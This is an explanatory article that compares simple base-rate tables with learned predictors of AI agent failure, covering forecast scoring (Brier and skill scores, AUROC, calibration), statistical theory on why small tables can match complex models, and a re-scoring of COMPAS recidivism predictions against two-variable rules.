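# When simple base rates match or beat learned predictors of AI failure

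## Base rates, learned predictors and how to compare them

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind in which some outcome occurred. If 30 of an AI system's last 100 attempts at a certain sort of job failed, the base rate of failure is 30%, and the simplest forecast is that the next attempt has a 30% chance of failing. The past cases used to calculate the rate are called the reference class. A base-rate table lists a rate for each category or combination of categories, such as task type and AI model, and the forecast for a new case is the matching rate. A learned predictor is a model fitted to many features of past cases to predict the outcome of a new one. Examples range from a regression with dozens of inputs to a large language model that reads the transcript of another system's work.

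In 1955, the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen complained that their colleagues almost never reported base rates for psychological tests, so nobody could tell whether a test led to more correct decisions than past rates alone would have. The same question applies to tools that predict the failure of AI agents, programs in which a language model takes many steps on its own to finish a task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates of 41% to 86.7% across seven agent frameworks, and a failing run can use a lot of time and computing before anyone learns how it ended. Forecasts of failure are therefore useful, but it is hard to find out how much of their accuracy a lookup table of past failure rates would have matched.

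### What counts as simple

A claim that "simple methods match complex ones" may refer to any of several simple methods. One overall rate gives every case the same number, so it can be right on average but cannot rank cases. A table of rates with a few cells can rank them, although all the cases in a cell tie. A regression on two or three variables fits weights, such as how much each extra hour of task length adds to the risk, and can estimate the risk even for combinations of values that are not in the past data. Such a regression is already a small learned predictor, so when it does well, it shows that a few features are enough, which is a weaker result than showing that past frequencies are enough.

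All the arithmetic uses one invented example. An AI system makes 1,000 runs, where a run is one attempt at one task, and 300 of them fail, for an overall failure rate of 30%. Half the runs are on short tasks, which fail 10% of the time, and half are on long tasks, which fail 50% of the time. The table has two cells, one for short tasks and one for long tasks.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, with failure counted as 1 and success as 0:

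Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who calls every run a coin toss scores 0.25 whatever happens. A constant forecast equal to the overall rate p scores p(1 − p), which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on short tasks and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on long ones, an average of 0.17. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, as *Calibration in Context* (2026) does, and for a yes-or-no question that doubles every figure.)

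Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that even a forecaster who knows the true probability of every case will score above zero when outcomes remain uncertain. In his simulations with true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect predictions had a median score of 0.167. If each long task in the example really has a 50% chance of failure, no predictor can expect to score below 0.25 on those runs. Brier scores also can't be compared directly across data sets. Where only 10% of runs fail, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09, which looks far better than the table's 0.17 even though that forecast can't distinguish between runs.

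A skill score deals with this by dividing by the error of a reference forecast on the same cases:

Skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the predictor ÷ Brier score of the reference)

Against the overall rate, the table's skill is 1 − 0.17/0.21 = 0.19. Zero means no better than the reference, so skill depends on which reference is used. If a learned predictor has a Brier score of 0.165, its skill is 0.34 against the coin toss, 0.21 against the overall rate and 0.03 against the table. All three scores are correct, but only the last measures how much the predictor improves on the two-number table.

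The same problem occurs in weather forecasting. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two small islands where forecasters can do no better than draw forecasts at random from each island's usual climate. Such forecasts should have zero skill. But when Hamill and Juras scored both islands together against the pooled rate, the forecasts appeared skilful, and more so the more the two climates differed. They prefer to analyse each climate separately. In the worked example, short and long tasks correspond to the two islands. A predictor that has learned only the length of the task has a skill of 0.19 against the overall rate, so the fair reference is the table of separate rates for short and long tasks.

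AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A tied pair counts as half, as *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) explains. This matters a lot for tables because they produce many ties. In the example, 300 failures and 700 successes make 210,000 pairs. In 112,500 of them, the failure is a long task and the success a short one, and the table ranks them correctly. In 12,500, the failure is the short task and the table ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 85,000 pairs are ties and count as 42,500. The AUROC is therefore 155,000/210,000, or about 0.74.

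That is a respectable figure for a forecast that uses nothing from the run. A table with one cell per task can score much higher on a mixed set of tasks, but *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) proves that such a table's AUROC among attempts at the same task is exactly 0.5.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of runs with a 20% forecast of failure should fail. Calibration alone is a weak test, because predicting the overall failure rate for every run passes it without ranking the runs. In an example from *Calibeating* (2022), rain and sun alternate daily and two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but one has a Brier score of 0 and the other 0.25. The scores differ because the Brier score combines ranking and calibration. The decomposition in *Calibration in Context* is miscalibration minus discrimination (how far the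 forecasts separate cases with different rates) plus the uncertainty of the outcome. For the two-cell table, this gives 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17.

A model can also rank cases well but be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, re-examined a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 new patients its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. They note that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but would steer even the women at the highest risk away from the surgery they need.

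The right measure depends on the decision. If a team can inspect only 100 of 1,000 runs, it needs to rank them, so AUROC is relevant. But when failures are rare, most of the top-ranked runs may be false alarms even if the ranking is good. A team that decides separately for each run whether a check is worthwhile needs calibrated probabilities. The Brier score and the skill score are suited to comparing two predictors on the same cases before anyone has decided how to weigh missed failures against unnecessary checks.

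Suppose a human check costs one unit and always catches a failure, while an uncaught failure costs three units. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the risk of failure is above one third. Someone who knows only the overall rate of 30% checks nothing and misses 300 failures, which costs 900 units. Someone with the table checks the 500 long tasks and misses 50 failures among the short ones, which costs 500 + 150 = 650 units. If the table's probabilities are halved to 5% and 25%, the AUROC is still 0.74, but no run reaches the threshold, so nobody checks anything and the cost returns to 900 units. Van Calster and colleagues conclude more generally that good discrimination and calibration do not by themselves justify using a model. Justifying it also requires counting the consequences of the decisions.

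### The ladder of baselines

The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather-forecast specialists, describes skill as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference, which can be chance, the most recent observation, or the long-run climate. For AI failures, the references can be ranked, with a coin toss below all the others.

| Baseline | Forecast for the next run | Brier score in the example | What a predictor shows by beating it |
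|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The long-run failure rate, 30% | 0.21 | It separates some cases from others |
| Last period's rate | The latest month's failure rate | 0.21 if the rate is steady | It does more than follow a trend |
| Table | 10% or 50%, by task length | 0.17 | It holds information beyond the categories |
| Small regression | A figure from two or three variables | 0.17 if task length is the only useful one | Its many features add something to the few |

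The ranking of these baselines can change. If an update to the AI system has halved the failure rate in both cells, to 5% and 25%, the old table scores 0.15. Last month's overall rate of 15% does better, at 0.1275, even though it ignores task length. AI systems change often enough that a comparison should include both the table and the recent overall rate, or an up-to-date table.

The baseline has to follow the same rules as the learned predictor about what data it can use. Hamill and Juras remark that forecasters commonly calculate the climate rate from the sample they are scoring, although independent data would be better. This hardly matters for one overall rate based on thousands of cases, but it matters a great deal for a table of several hundred small cells, because each cell's rate is calculated from the few outcomes it is then used to predict. This is leakage, the use of information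 that would not be available when the prediction is needed, and it inflates the score of a table as well as that of a learned predictor.

### Choosing the reference class

To calculate a base rate, someone has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count, and the data alone don't determine that choice. Suppose an AI model new to the company is about to attempt a database migration. Past database migrations failed 10% of the time, while the model's own past runs, none of them migrations, failed 50% of the time. Both rates are accurate, and the new attempt belongs to both classes, database migrations and runs by this model, neither of which contains the other. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Learned predictors have it too, because fitting a model amounts to automatically choosing which past cases to treat as alike.

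Narrowing the reference class to fit the case better leaves fewer past cases for estimating its failure rate. If the two rates in the worked example come from 20 past runs per cell, sampling error raises the table's expected Brier score from 0.17 to about 0.18. With five runs per cell, the score rises to 0.204, and the table loses nearly all its advantage over a well-measured overall rate. With four, the table does worse than the overall rate.

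There may be no way to tell which reference class is right for a single run, but the forecasts that each choice of class produces can be scored over thousands of runs. Where two tables of base rates disagree, researchers can collect the runs where they differ and check which table's rates were closer to the outcomes. The freedom to choose classes is also a hazard in research, because an investigator who tries twenty ways of grouping past runs and reports the one that matched the complex model has fitted a model by hand.

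### A tie and a win

Showing that a simple method matches a complex one takes different evidence from showing that it beats it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an example of a tie, using two ways of combining three warning signals from agent transcripts. Equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.859, and weights tuned on known failures gave 0.862.

When a simple method ties with a complex one, the simple method is usually the better practical choice because it takes less compute and is easier to inspect. The textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* says that a new method that fails to beat simple benchmarks is "not worth considering". But the complex model may still have learned something, since two predictors with equal scores can be right about different cases, and combining them may then beat both.

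A win for the simple method is a stronger claim than a tie, because it means the complex method would make forecasts worse even if it were free to run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested two large language models on detecting agent runs that were failing or stagnating. Their AUROCs lay between 0.49 and 0.57, and every interval included 0.5. A logistic regression on the same stretches of the runs reached 0.62 for failures, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.68, so only the regression beat guessing. This doesn't quite prove that it beat the language models, which would require an interval for the difference itself. The regression is also a small fitted model, so the result is little evidence about base rates.

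The most common mistake is to read "no significant difference" as a tie. Van Calster and colleagues warn of the same error in calibration tests, where someone takes a non-significant result from a small sample to mean that the model is well calibrated. Showing a tie requires a margin, which is the smallest difference anyone would care about. Suppose the margin is 0.01 in Brier score, where lower is better. If the interval for the learned predictor's score minus the base-rate table's runs from −0.006 to 0.002, they tie. An interval from −0.04 to 0.036 is too wide to show whether they tie or one is better. If the whole interval lies above zero, the table is better.

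### Three things to predict about AI

"Predicting AI failure" can mean predicting that a task will defeat the system, that a particular run or output is bad, or that a deployment as a whole will have a certain failure rate. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues distinguish the first two by the decisions they inform. Knowing how difficult a task is helps people decide where to allocate compute, which model to use and whether to attempt the task at all. Deciding whether to stop a run in progress requires evidence from that run that distinguishes it from other attempts at the same task. A base-rate table suits the first kind of decision but provides only a starting point for the second.

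A deployment's failure rate is a single share over thousands of future runs, and AUROC doesn't measure how well a method forecasts it. The overall base rate can't rank runs, but it may be enough for this forecast. At 30%, it predicts 300 failures in the next 1,000 runs. The forecast becomes unreliable when the mix of tasks changes. If long tasks grow from half of the work to three quarters, the overall rate still predicts 30% failures, while the two-cell table, reweighted for the new mix, predicts 40%.

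## Theory: why a small table can match a large model

A flexible learned predictor can represent anything a base-rate table can. It could learn the failure rates of short and long tasks and also use whatever else affects the outcome, so it isn't obvious why a table would match it. Statisticians and psychologists have proposed several reasons, each of which depends on conditions that may not hold for a given set of AI runs.

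### Bias and variance

A forecast can miss the true risk because the method is too crude to express it, as when a single rate covers both short and long tasks. Statisticians call that error bias. A method may also be able to express the risk but have too few past cases to pin it down, so that another sample of cases would have produced a different forecast. That error is variance. For squared error, the parts add up:

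expected squared error = unpredictable variation in the outcome + bias² + variance

In the invented example, where short tasks fail 10% of the time and long tasks 50%, the overall rate is wrong by 20 points on every run, so its squared bias is 0.04. The two-cell table has no bias, but a rate estimated from n runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which averages 0.17/n over the two cells. With four runs per cell, that variance is above 0.04, which is why the table predicts less accurately than the overall rate.

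Every further split involves the same tradeoff. Suppose the tasks also involve ten programming languages, five of which raise the failure rate by 5 points while the other five lower it by 5. Splitting by language gives a table with 20 cells, which would lower the Brier score by 0.05² = 0.0025 if each cell's failure rate were known exactly. But with 1,000 past runs, each cell has only 50, and estimation error adds about 0.0034. The 20-cell table therefore scores slightly worse than the two-cell one, at 0.1709 against 0.1703, even though language does affect the failure rate. With 10,000 runs, estimation error adds only about 0.0003, and the larger table scores better.

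The same reversal appears in real data. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed a data set on house prices. They compared linear regression with a rule that chooses between two options using only the most predictive feature on which the two differ. The rule did better with 20 training cases, and the regression did better with 100.

### The flat maximum

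A second reason is that many different weightings of the same inputs give nearly the same predictions. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes used exam scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity to predict professors' ratings of 111 graduate students. A regression fitted to half the students gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings of the rest. When Dawes put the three inputs on a common scale and added them, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19 with the ratings, though only 23 students had usable scores for that comparison.

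Dawes's explanation is that accuracy has a "flat maximum", meaning it hardly changes when the weights move slightly away from the best ones. If X and Y are unrelated and have equal variance, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y already correlate 0.80. If X and Y correlate 0.5, the two scores correlate 0.93. Equal weights therefore lose little accuracy when they are wrong, and they have no sampling variance because they aren't estimated from data. Dawes estimated that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per input to match equal weights. His own comparisons roughly fit this. With 90 students and ten inputs, equal weights beat regression by 0.60 to 0.57, but with 861 psychiatric patients and 11 inputs, regression did better, by 0.46 to 0.34.

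A small table based on a count of warning signs can also match a regression. For example, a team could count how many of five signs a task shows and look up the past failure rate for that count in a six-row table. If the signs tend to occur together, fitted weights would rank the tasks in much the same order as the count does. People still have to choose the signs and know whether each one predicts more or fewer failures. Dawes said this explicitly, and added the condition that each input should push the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others.

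Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, offered a proof that equal weights lose little accuracy even when the correct weights are known. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, pointed out that the proof's premises can hold for at most three inputs, because four uncorrelated inputs of the assumed strength would explain more than 100% of the variation. Rozeboom agreed that equal weights are often nearly optimal, but only when the inputs correlate well enough and the best weights are not too unequal.

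Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that a correlation doesn't account for how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most decisions involve picking the best few from a list, for which a ranking is enough. But a team that decides run by run whether a check is worthwhile needs the probability of failure, and a sum of inputs doesn't provide one until someone matches it to past failure rates.

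Researchers also disagree about how often equal weights beat regression. *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions* (Dana and Dawes, 2004) compared the methods extensively on real and synthetic data and strongly favored simple weights. *Simpler Isn't Better* (Nelson, 2018) partly replicated the simulations, using only settings plausible in the social sciences, and concluded that researchers should keep ordinary regression except in the rare case of strong prior knowledge. Parpart and colleagues help explain the disagreement. When they told both methods whether each input was positively or negatively related to the outcome, ordinary regression beat equal weights on the 20 data sets they used. Regression lost its advantage when it had to learn these directions from small samples and could get them wrong. In all 20 data sets, the best method was between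 the two, adjusting its weights to the data but less freely than ordinary regression.

### The first splits

Robert Holte's *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993) tested 1R, a program that groups past cases by one attribute and predicts the most common outcome in each group. 1R is a base-rate table with one column that gives yes-or-no forecasts instead of rates. Across 16 data sets, it was on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4, a leading program of the time that builds decision trees from many attributes. Without two of those data sets, the average gap was 3.1 points.

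The averages combine two different situations. On a breast cancer data set, always predicting the more common outcome was right 70.3% of the time, 1R 68.7% and C4 72.0%. 1R came close to C4 because the data contained little that helped predict the outcome, and the overall base rate did better than 1R. On a data set of chess endgames, 1R was right 67.6% of the time and C4 99.2%. A chess position fully determines whether White can win, but the result depends on combinations of pieces that no single column captures.

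In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand turned such findings into a general argument. He begins with equally predictive inputs that are correlated with one another, so later inputs mostly repeat information that earlier ones already provided. If each input correlates 0.5 with the outcome and 0.5 with every other input, the first accounts for 25% of the variation in the outcome, the second adds another 8% and the third 4%. The total can never exceed 50%, however many inputs are added.

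Hand then took ten data sets at random and compared the error rates of three methods: always guessing the most common class, linear discriminant analysis (a method from the 1930s that separates classes with a weighted sum), and the best method in the published literature. Linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over guessing. On one data set, the error rate was 35% for guessing, 22% for linear discriminant analysis and 20% for the best method.

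Jerome Friedman, a statistician who developed several of the newer methods, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. In *Comment* (2006), he noted that the old method made at least 45% more errors than the best one on more than half the data sets, and nearly six times as many on one. A post office that misreads twice as many zip codes pays twice as much to redirect the mail, whatever share of the total improvement its method has achieved. Friedman also objected to using error rates, because they depend only on whether a method puts each case on the right side of a threshold. If a case's true risk is 40% and the forecast is 10%, both fall below one half, so correcting the forecast improves the Brier score but leaves the error rate unchanged. Hand's range of 85% to 100% is therefore weak evidence about probability forecasts. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand accepts the zip code example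 and explains that he used error rates because most published comparisons did.

Diminishing returns are common but not guaranteed. Robert Stine, in *Comment* (2006), constructed four inputs that each look useless alone but whose errors cancel when all four are added together. The first explains 3% of the variation, the first two 11%, the first three 24% and all four 100%. Stine also mentions a real bankruptcy model that predicted much worse without interactions, which are effects of one input that depend on another. Holte, in *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006), compared decision trees that use one question with trees that use two. On most of 15 data sets, the second question added less accuracy than the first, but on the chess endgames the first added 14 points and the second 21.

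### Drift and wrong labels

Hand also argues that changing conditions and faulty records can erase whatever small gain remains. Using data on 92,258 personal loans from a British bank, he trained a linear method and a decision tree on every other customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to later applicants. The tree did better at first, but its lead had nearly disappeared by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, so the bank would have reached roughly that customer before it knew how the first 5,000 loans had turned out and could use the tree.

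Friedman answered that modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they follow the training data, and that analysts who expect drift should set it more cautiously. Old methods have a fixed level of caution, which may be too low. Hand agreed, but added that someone who doesn't know how much drift to expect has no reason to think the cautious modern model will do better than the simple old one. Ross Gayler's *Comment* (2006) suggests a compromise from credit scoring, in which analysts fit the stable linear model first and then fit a tree to its errors, so that most of the prediction comes from the part more likely to last. A team could do the same with AI failures by starting from the base-rate table and using a learned predictor to adjust its figures.

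Wrong labels shrink the differences a predictor is supposed to find. Suppose a grader marks 5% of failed runs as successes and 5% of successful runs as failures. Short tasks with a true failure rate of 10% will then appear to fail 14% of the time, while long tasks with a true rate of 50% will still appear to fail 50% of the time. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 36, and smaller differences shrink in the same proportion. A large gap is still easy to detect, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between programming languages may become too small to distinguish from estimation error. Hand concludes that analysts with such labels should stick to simpler models. Friedman prefers fitting methods that give less weight to individual surprising outcomes.

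### Noise and near-equal models

No method can predict the part of the variation in outcomes that nothing in the records determines. The size of that part depends on what the records contain. A predictor given only the task cannot anticipate that an AI system will misread a file halfway through, but a monitor with access to the run might detect it. Hand suggests that adding a well-chosen new variable usually improves a classifier more than switching to a more sophisticated method. So a tie between a table and a learned predictor that use the same few columns is little evidence of how well a predictor with access to the whole transcript would perform.

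Incomplete records also tend to hide complicated patterns more than simple ones. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* with a true state that analysts observe only through an imperfect measurement. Both the state and the measurement follow a bell curve. If their correlation is 0.5, a linear effect of the true state appears at half its strength in the measured data, a quadratic effect at a quarter and a cubic effect at an eighth.

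Noise may also make it more likely that a simple model is among the best available. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, argues that random outcomes make a flexible model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, which makes overfitting easier. Analysts respond by moving to a simpler class of models. This removes bad models much faster than good ones, so a larger share of the remaining models belong to the Rashomon set, the group that predicts almost as well as the best model in its class. When good models are this common, there is a fair chance that an even simpler class contains one too.

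The argument requires that simple functions can approximate the complex ones well enough, a condition that *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states directly. It gives no reason to expect a simple model to match a complex one when a complicated rule determines the outcomes without noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents this as the contrasting case, and it is roughly the situation in the chess data. The argument also doesn't imply that the simple model will be a table of base rates, or that models with equal scores on past cases will stay equal when conditions change.

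### Repairing small cells

Analysts don't have to choose between trusting a cell with few runs and deleting it. Shrinkage pulls each cell's rate towards the overall rate, and pulls harder when the cell has fewer runs:

shrunken rate = (failures in the cell + m × overall rate) ÷ (runs in the cell + m)

The prior weight m acts like m imaginary runs that failed at the overall rate. For example, a cell with 3 failures in 5 runs has a raw rate of 60%. If the overall rate is 20% and the prior weight is 20 runs, the cell's shrunken rate is (3 + 4)/(5 + 20) = 7/25, or 28%. With 300 failures in 500 runs, the shrunken rate would be 58%. A cell with no runs gets the overall rate of 20%.

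The best weight m is the variance of outcomes within cells divided by the variance of true rates between cells. With an overall rate of 20%, a weight of 20 suits cells whose true rates typically lie about 9 percentage points from the average. The rates for short and long tasks differ much more, so the best weight there is 0.17/0.04, or about four runs. With four runs per cell, the raw table is not expected to beat the overall rate's Brier score of 0.21, but the shrunken table is, with an expected score of 0.191.

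Psychologists worked out the general principle of shrinkage decades ago. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes Darlington's analysis of multiplying an estimated regression weight by a number between 0 and 1. Some shrinkage always lowers the expected error, because a small amount reduces variance by more than it adds in squared bias. Most modern learned predictors already shrink their estimates in some way. A comparison should therefore shrink the table's estimates too, with m chosen on past runs only. Otherwise, the learned predictor may win just because the table relies too heavily on rates from small cells.

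### When a learned predictor should win

A large dataset favours the learned predictor, because variance falls as cases accumulate but the bias of a crude table does not. The amount of data needed depends on how many features the model uses and how small their effects are. In the programming-language example, the extra cells began to improve predictions somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 runs.

Strong interactions between features also favour a learned predictor. Suppose an AI model often fails on long tasks in one programming language, but not on short tasks in that language or long tasks in other languages. Separate failure rates for length and language would miss this. A table with a cell for every combination would catch it, but each new column multiplies the number of cells, whereas a learned predictor can search for the few combinations that matter.

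A table can't use raw text or images until a person or program has sorted them into categories, but whoever does the sorting need not also make the prediction. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors coded the biopsies of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated overall severity. Their ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. The equivalent for AI transcripts would be a language model that marks whether certain warning signs are present and a small table that converts the marks into a risk.

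A complicated pattern stays useful when conditions are stable. Lin and colleagues prove a simple version of this for two predictors that share a correct linear part, where only the more flexible one has also learned a nonlinear pattern. If the pattern keeps its shape but changes in strength, using it helps as long as more than half its strength remains. For example, a combination of features might raise the failure rate by 10 percentage points in the training data. If an update to the AI system cuts that effect to 4 points, the flexible predictor is off by 6 points and the simpler one by 4. If the effect falls only to 6 points, the flexible predictor is off by 4 and the simpler one by 6. Simple methods are also vulnerable to changes in the simple relationship they rely on, just as a table's rates can go out of date.

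When a table has no past cases for a kind of task, it can only use the failure rate for a broader group of tasks. A learned predictor can estimate the new task's failure rate from features it shares with other tasks. A small regression can do this too, and both methods depend on those features having the same relationship to failure in the new task.

Theory doesn't determine the size of the gain in any particular domain. In the example, half of the long tasks fail. If half of the long tasks have a 40% risk of failure and the rest have a 60% risk, a predictor that assigned each task its true risk would lower the Brier score on long tasks from 0.25 to 0.24. If the true risks are 10% and 90%, it would lower the score to 0.09. The base-rate table gives 50% in both cases, so measuring the possible gain requires testing predictors on runs they have not seen. Even then, a tie between a predictor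 and the table may mean that the risks barely differ or that nobody has yet recorded the feature that separates them.

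## Re-scoring court records: recidivism tools against two-variable rules

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published *Factors determining success or failure on parole*, which drew on the records of 3,000 men released from Illinois prisons. He scored each man on 21 factors, such as work record and type of offence, giving one point for each factor that placed him in a group with a better-than-average record on parole. Dawes defended this kind of equal weighting 50 years later. Burgess then worked out the share of men with each score who had broken parole, which made a base-rate table. The rate was 1.5% among men with at least 16 points and 76% among those with fewer than five. Burgess thought such rates could be wrong about any one man but would hold for a large number by "the law of averages". According to the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, four US states used statistical models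 in parole decisions in the 1980s, and 26 did by the 2000s.

Later tools collect more information about each person and combine it in more elaborate ways. Researchers can test whether that helps by re-scoring old cases. They take people whom a tool has already scored, check court records to see who was arrested again, and score the same people with a simpler method. This lets them compare both methods on the same cases without waiting for new outcomes.

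### COMPAS and the Broward County records

The best-known test of this kind concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of recidivism (committing another crime). It had assessed more than a million people since 1998, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Its questionnaire has up to 137 items.

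In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) used the records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and randomly sampled 1,000 of them. Police rearrested 48% of the sample within two years, so always predicting "no rearrest" would have been correct for about 52%.

Dressel and Farid first compared COMPAS with people who had no known expertise. They paid 400 online participants to read short descriptions of 50 defendants each. Each description gave the defendant's age, sex, charge, the severity of the charge, and three counts of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, re-analysed the answers and found that individual accuracy ranged from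 38% to 80%, with an average of 62%. Twenty participants judged each defendant, and their majority vote was more accurate than the average individual.

| Measure | COMPAS | Majority of 20 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| False positives, Black defendants | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| False positives, white defendants | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| False negatives, Black defendants | 30.9% | 29.2% |
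| False negatives, white defendants | 47.9% | 40.3% |

The error rates come from a news report and the AUROCs from Dressel and Farid's reply to a journalist, both reprinted in the AI Incident Database. A false positive is a defendant the method predicted would be rearrested but who wasn't, and a false negative is the reverse. Both methods wrongly predicted rearrest more often for Black defendants, although the volunteers in this comparison didn't know the defendants' race.

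Dressel and Farid then replaced the volunteers with small statistical models. A logistic regression on the same seven facts was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019). A regression on two of those facts, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well, at roughly 67%. Its error rates by race were also close to those of COMPAS.

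None of these gaps is large enough to show that one method is more accurate. The volunteers' majority and COMPAS agreed on 692 of the 1,000 defendants. On the other 308, exactly one of them was right, and the accuracies imply that it was the volunteers 163 times and COMPAS 145 times. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy therefore runs from about −1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. That rules out a large advantage for COMPAS, but it doesn't show that the two are within, say, one point of each other. When they agreed, they were right 73% of the time, so a court with both predictions would have known more than a court with only one.

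Dressel and Farid fitted their regressions to Broward County defendants and tested them on other defendants from the same county. This gave the regressions an advantage over COMPAS, a general product that many courts use, so part of their success may come from local data rather than from simplicity.

### Two inputs against 137

The study became famous for the contrast between two inputs and 137. Equivant, the developer of COMPAS, formerly called Northpointe, disputes that contrast and says the prediction uses only six data points, according to another article in the AI Incident Database. The rest of the questionnaire serves other purposes, such as identifying what help a person needs.

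The documentation is consistent with far fewer than 137 inputs. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) describe a general risk score that combines current age, age at first arrest, and three subscales, for criminal involvement, education and work, and substance abuse. The subscales use 26 questionnaire items, so the score has 28 inputs in total, or five if each subscale counts as one, which is close to Equivant's six.

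COMPAS is also a weak representative of complex models. Rudin and colleagues note that it grew out of sociological theory rather than machine learning, and its documentation describes a weighted sum. A tie with COMPAS therefore shows that a court could do without this product, but is little evidence of what a flexible learned predictor could achieve. Better evidence comes from Dressel and Farid's own more complicated algorithms, which never improved on the two-variable version, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Farid concluded that "there's no signal" left for a better algorithm to find. But those algorithms used only the same seven facts, so his conclusion doesn't extend to everything a court could know about a defendant.

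Bansak's re-analysis used Brier scores and found slightly more room for improvement. On the 1,000 defendants the volunteers judged, a constant forecast of 48% scores 0.250. A logistic regression on the seven facts scored about 0.210, for a skill of 0.16. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, scored between 0.203 and 0.210, for a skill of 0.16 to 0.19. The boosted trees may have been a little better, but the regression achieved most of the improvement over the constant forecast.

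The volunteers did much worse by this measure. Bansak treated the share of the 20 volunteers who predicted rearrest as a probability, and these shares scored 0.240, a skill of 0.04. Too many of the votes were nearly unanimous, so the crowd was overconfident. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never presented the vote shares as probabilities. Still, a court that wanted to weigh detention against the risk of another crime could not have used the shares without correcting them first.

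### What the small rules contain

Even one variable gets close to COMPAS in accuracy. The blog post *Recidivism* applied OneR, a version of Holte's one-variable program 1R, to the Broward County data. The resulting rule used the number of prior offences and predicted rearrest for anyone with more than two. It was correct for 948 of 1,443 defendants whose records were not used to build the rule, or 65.7%. The published results amount to a two-cell base-rate table, with a rearrest rate of about 33% for defendants with two or fewer priors and about 62% for those with more.

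That table's Brier score is about 0.23, against 0.247 for a constant forecast on the same people, so its skill is about 0.08. That is only about half the skill of the seven-fact regression, although their accuracies are within two points. The comparison is rough because the test defendants were not the same as Bansak's. Accuracy doesn't reflect the difference in skill because, as Friedman objected to Hand, it depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast falls.

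Adding age gives a rule that still fits on a card. In 2017, Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published a program called CORELS, which searches for the short list of if-then rules that best trades accuracy against length. For the Broward County data, it produced three rules and a default. Rearranged by age, they make this table:

| Defendant | Predict rearrest within two years if |
|---|---|
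| Man aged 18 to 20 | Always |
| Woman aged 18 to 20 | Four or more prior offences |
| Anyone aged 21 to 23 | Two or more prior offences |
| Anyone aged 24 or over | Four or more prior offences |

Route Fifty reports that these rules predicted recidivism as well as COMPAS. They depend mainly on age and criminal record, and sex matters only for the youngest defendants. Oddly, they classify a woman of 22 with two prior offences as high risk, but not a woman of 20 with the same record. Anyone can see this and argue about it, which is hard to do with a proprietary formula.

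Rudin and colleagues think the main practical reason to prefer a simple rule when accuracy is equal is that errors in applying it are easier to spot. They found many Broward County defendants with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores, but could not tell whether the low scores came from a typing error, a calculation mistake or the formula working as intended. A judge who had memorized a simple rule's table would notice at once if someone had applied it to the wrong number of convictions.

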